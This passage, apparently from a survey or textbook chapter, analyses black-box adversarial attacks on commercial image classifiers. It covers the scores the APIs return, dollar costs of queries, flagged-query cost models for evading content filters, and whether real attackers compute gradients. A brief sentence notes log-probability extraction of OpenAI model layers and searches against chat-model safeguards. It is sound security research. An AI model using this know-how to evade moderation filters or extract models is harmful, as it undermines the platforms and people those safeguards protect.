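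The stated purpose of these steps is to keep results stable when Google upgrades the model, but they also hide most of the information a score-based attack needs. A five-step rating carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with about 13 for a score with four decimals, and it changes only when the image's underlying score crosses one of the four thresholds between steps. The rating is still more useful to an attacker than a yes-or-no answer, because a move from "very likely" to "likely" shows progress.

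Amazon Rekognition returns a confidence value with every label. By default it leaves out labels below 55%, so in a targeted attack the first reply would rarely include the target class. But users can change that threshold and receive up to 1,000 labels per image, so their settings partly determine how close the reply comes to giving a confidence value for every class.

The table adds three examples of other kinds of reply. Ilyas and colleagues described the Clarifai detector and Google Photos in 2018, and the face recognizer is an example from Suya and colleagues.

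| System | Reply | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's detector for explicit images (2018) | Probability that the image is explicit | All scores, since there are only two classes |
| Google Cloud Vision, general labels | Ten labels by default, with scores | Partial scores |
| Amazon Rekognition | Up to 1,000 labels, with confidence values | Partial scores |
| Google Cloud Vision, unsafe content | One of five steps per category | Very coarse scores |
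| Google Photos (2018) | Labels in order, without scores | Ranked labels |
| A face recognizer | Match or no match | Label only |

For a language model, the equivalent of these scores is the log probability of each likely next token. Carlini and colleagues used these log probabilities in 2024 to recover the last layer of models sold by OpenAI. Researchers have also studied attacks on the safeguards of chat models that search using only yes-or-no answers.

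Real services limit what an attacker can send as well as what they return. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many label-only attacks search for the decision boundary in much finer steps than this. Score-based attacks have the same problem. ZOO's step of 0.0001 would disappear when the attacker saved the image. With the noise of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests, about 95% of the colour values would round back to their original values. An attacker can take larger steps, but query counts measured without rounding may then be too low.

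### The price in money

In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed $1.50 per 1,000 images in September 2025. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* listed $1.00 in July 2026, falling to $0.80 after the first million images in a month. Oracle charged $0.25 in March 2025. The next table applies these prices, without free allowances, to the median query counts that Ilyas and colleagues measured for their three targeted attacks.

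| Reply | Median queries | Clarifai, 2018 | Google | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | $28 | $17 | $12 | $3 |
| Top class and its score | 49,624 | $119 | $74 | $50 | $12 |
| Top class only | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | $4,050 | $2,360 | $675 |

These costs are calculated from the query counts of attacks on Inception-v3, not from real attacks on these companies, whose models may be easier or harder to fool.

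Better attacks have lowered the cost far more than cheaper queries have. At Google's price, Square Attack's median of 2,859 queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3 would cost about $4.30, and the rough estimate of 50,000 queries for a targeted attack with labels alone would cost $75. Untargeted attacks on the same network took an average of 197 queries with scores and 377 with labels alone, which would cost $0.30 and $0.57. Google's first 1,000 images each month are free, so either untargeted attack would normally cost nothing. Hiding the scores is therefore no financial obstacle to an attacker who wants one image misclassified with any wrong label.

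The 800 queries that Papernot and colleagues needed to train a substitute would cost $1.20. Cost matters more to an attacker who wants thousands of targeted examples, because each one requires a separate search.

Rate limits aren't much of an obstacle either. As of August 2026, Google Cloud let customers submit 1,800 images a minute for label detection by default, and they could ask for more. At that rate, the three attacks in the table would take about 6 minutes, 28 minutes and 25 hours.

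### When some queries cost more than others

A fixed price per query makes sense for a company that sells image recognition. It makes less sense for a social network that uses a classifier to block forbidden images, where an ordinary holiday photograph costs the sender nothing and a blocked image may cost them their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count two kinds of query. A flagged query is one that the target puts in the class the attacker is trying to escape. If $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number of flagged ones, the cost of an attack is

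$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Label-only searches do badly on this measure, because they work right beside the decision boundary, where about half of all random steps get flagged. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, the share of flagged queries ranged from 50% for HopSkipJump under the $\ell_\infty$ norm to 84% for the Boundary Attack. (ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so in this test Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query as flagged if it got the original image's label.)

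Existing attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries as by total queries. Attacks designed to reduce flagged queries change that order. Debenedetti and colleagues modified several attacks so that they make fewer flagged queries but many more unflagged ones. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median $\ell_2$ distance of 10. The figures for the two modified attacks are calculated from ratios in the paper. The last two columns give the total cost, in millions of ordinary queries, if a flagged query costs 1,000 or 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

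| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost at 1,000 | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 | 49.8 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3.8 | 38.4 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.5 | 15.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Opt, modified | about 1,670,000 | 686 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| HopSkipJump, modified | about 1,130,000 | 611 | 1.7 | 7.2 |

Opt is the oldest of the ray searches and the least efficient attack in the table, but its modified version has fewer queries flagged than the original HopSkipJump. By these counts, the modified Opt attack is cheaper than the original HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The modified HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only above a ratio of about 3,300. The paper suggests that its $\ell_2$ attacks become worthwhile at a ratio of roughly 1,000, which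 looks too low.

Debenedetti and colleagues roughly estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, based on the rules of two social media companies. In 2023, Meta let users upload 1,000 photographs to a single album, and restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations". Either version of HopSkipJump could be the cheaper attack, depending on where the true ratio falls within the estimated range.

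The result is clearer under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. To reach a median change of 8/255, RayS made 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. The modified version made about 390, of which about 103 were flagged. Making about 62 more queries to avoid about 141 flagged ones benefits the attacker even if a flagged query is only somewhat worse for them than an unflagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS against a commercial detector of explicit content, using 200 images rather than the three to five usual in attacks on commercial systems. The detector rates images from 1 to 5, and they counted ratings of 4 or 5 as flagged. RayS reached a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable, after 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The modified attack made 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. At Google's price, the queries would cost $0.34 for RayS and $0.47 for the modified attack. Under rules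 like Meta's, 79 flagged images would be 11 times the number that brings the first restriction, and 172 would be about 25 times, so the penalties would matter far more than the price of the queries in an attack on a filter like this.

Counting only flagged queries also reduces the advantage of having probabilities. A score-based attack such as Square Attack stops at the first misclassification, so every query before the last one is flagged. If only three quarters of the queries in the label-only attack ADBA-md were flagged, as with RayS, the advantage of scores would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4 on Inception-v3 and from about 9 to 7 on ResNet-50. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would return scores at all.

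A transfer attack produces no flagged queries until the attacker submits the final image. Training a substitute on the target's own labels does produce them, because the attacker needs labelled examples from both sides of the boundary, and the filter flags the ones on the forbidden side. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Papernot and colleagues' 800 queries a real filter would have flagged.

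*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that Debenedetti and colleagues overlooked the cost of ordinary queries, and that their attacks can make millions of these for every hundred flagged. It argues for attacks that can adapt to any ratio between the costs of flagged and ordinary queries. The objection is partly unfair, because Debenedetti and colleagues included ordinary queries in their 2023 formula and compared several ratios. But they often set the cost of ordinary queries to zero when designing and comparing attacks. At Google's price, the 1.67 million queries of the modified Opt attack would cost about $2,500, compared with less than $3 for HopSkipJump.

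### Do real attackers search like this?

All these calculations assume that an attacker would run such a search. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Several of them work in industry. The idea came from a July 2022 research seminar, where participants from companies kept observing that "real attackers guess".

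As part of their evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or from anyone computing gradients. This is weak evidence, because an attack that gets past a filter unnoticed may never be reported.

Their study of phishing used data from a security company's deep learning detector for fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found techniques that had been known for decades.

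The experts saw only pages the detector was uncertain about, which limits what this sample can prove. If an attack had pushed a page well past the decision boundary, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and no expert would have seen it. The sample is better evidence against the use of label-only searches that minimize the change, since those end right beside the boundary, where this detector was uncertain.

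A second case study concerns Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate. An attacker would find it hard to tell which layer had rejected a message or how the classifier had labeled it. This gives the attacker less to work with than label-only access as defined here, in which one model promptly answers each query.

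The third case study suggests that queries may be the wrong thing to count. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. At Google's price, the 288 extra queries would have cost $0.43, so few people outside a contest would have spent extra time to avoid them.

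Researchers seldom report what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

Newer work supports parts of their argument. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had got past every layer of security. To examine them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, which hides a page's real content from automated scanners. An attacker can cloak a page without finding a classifier's decision boundary. The study includes only messages that recipients recognized, so it can't show how the unnoticed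 ones worked.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are the most practical attack on systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Its reasons are that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and were never meant to query it, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels. This conclusion is convenient for the paper, which also argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks in this field achieve too little for what they require.

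An automated attack doesn't have to compute gradients, as Square Attack and RayS show. The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient to decide which changes to a file are worth trying, but the paper argues that an attacker who never computes gradients might follow much the same strategy and pick the candidates at random. Automated guessing is then a slower version of the same attack, and researchers can measure how much slower it is.

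Automated attacks are also useful to defenders even if no criminal runs them, because they estimate the worst that anyone could do within a given perturbation budget. If a strong search can't find a misclassification within a budget of 8/255, a person who guesses probably won't either.

But a real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. A phisher can redesign the whole page as long as the victim still believes it, and robustness to small pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to a redesign. So the two sides are partly measuring different things. Tests with a fixed budget measure how a model behaves near inputs it already handles correctly, while most of the phishing pages that the commercial detector had trouble with were far from anything it had seen.

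Apruzzese and colleagues say the research they criticize has significant findings. When they presented the paper in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. Withholding scores is one such defence, and it might be enough to make a less determined attacker go back to guessing.
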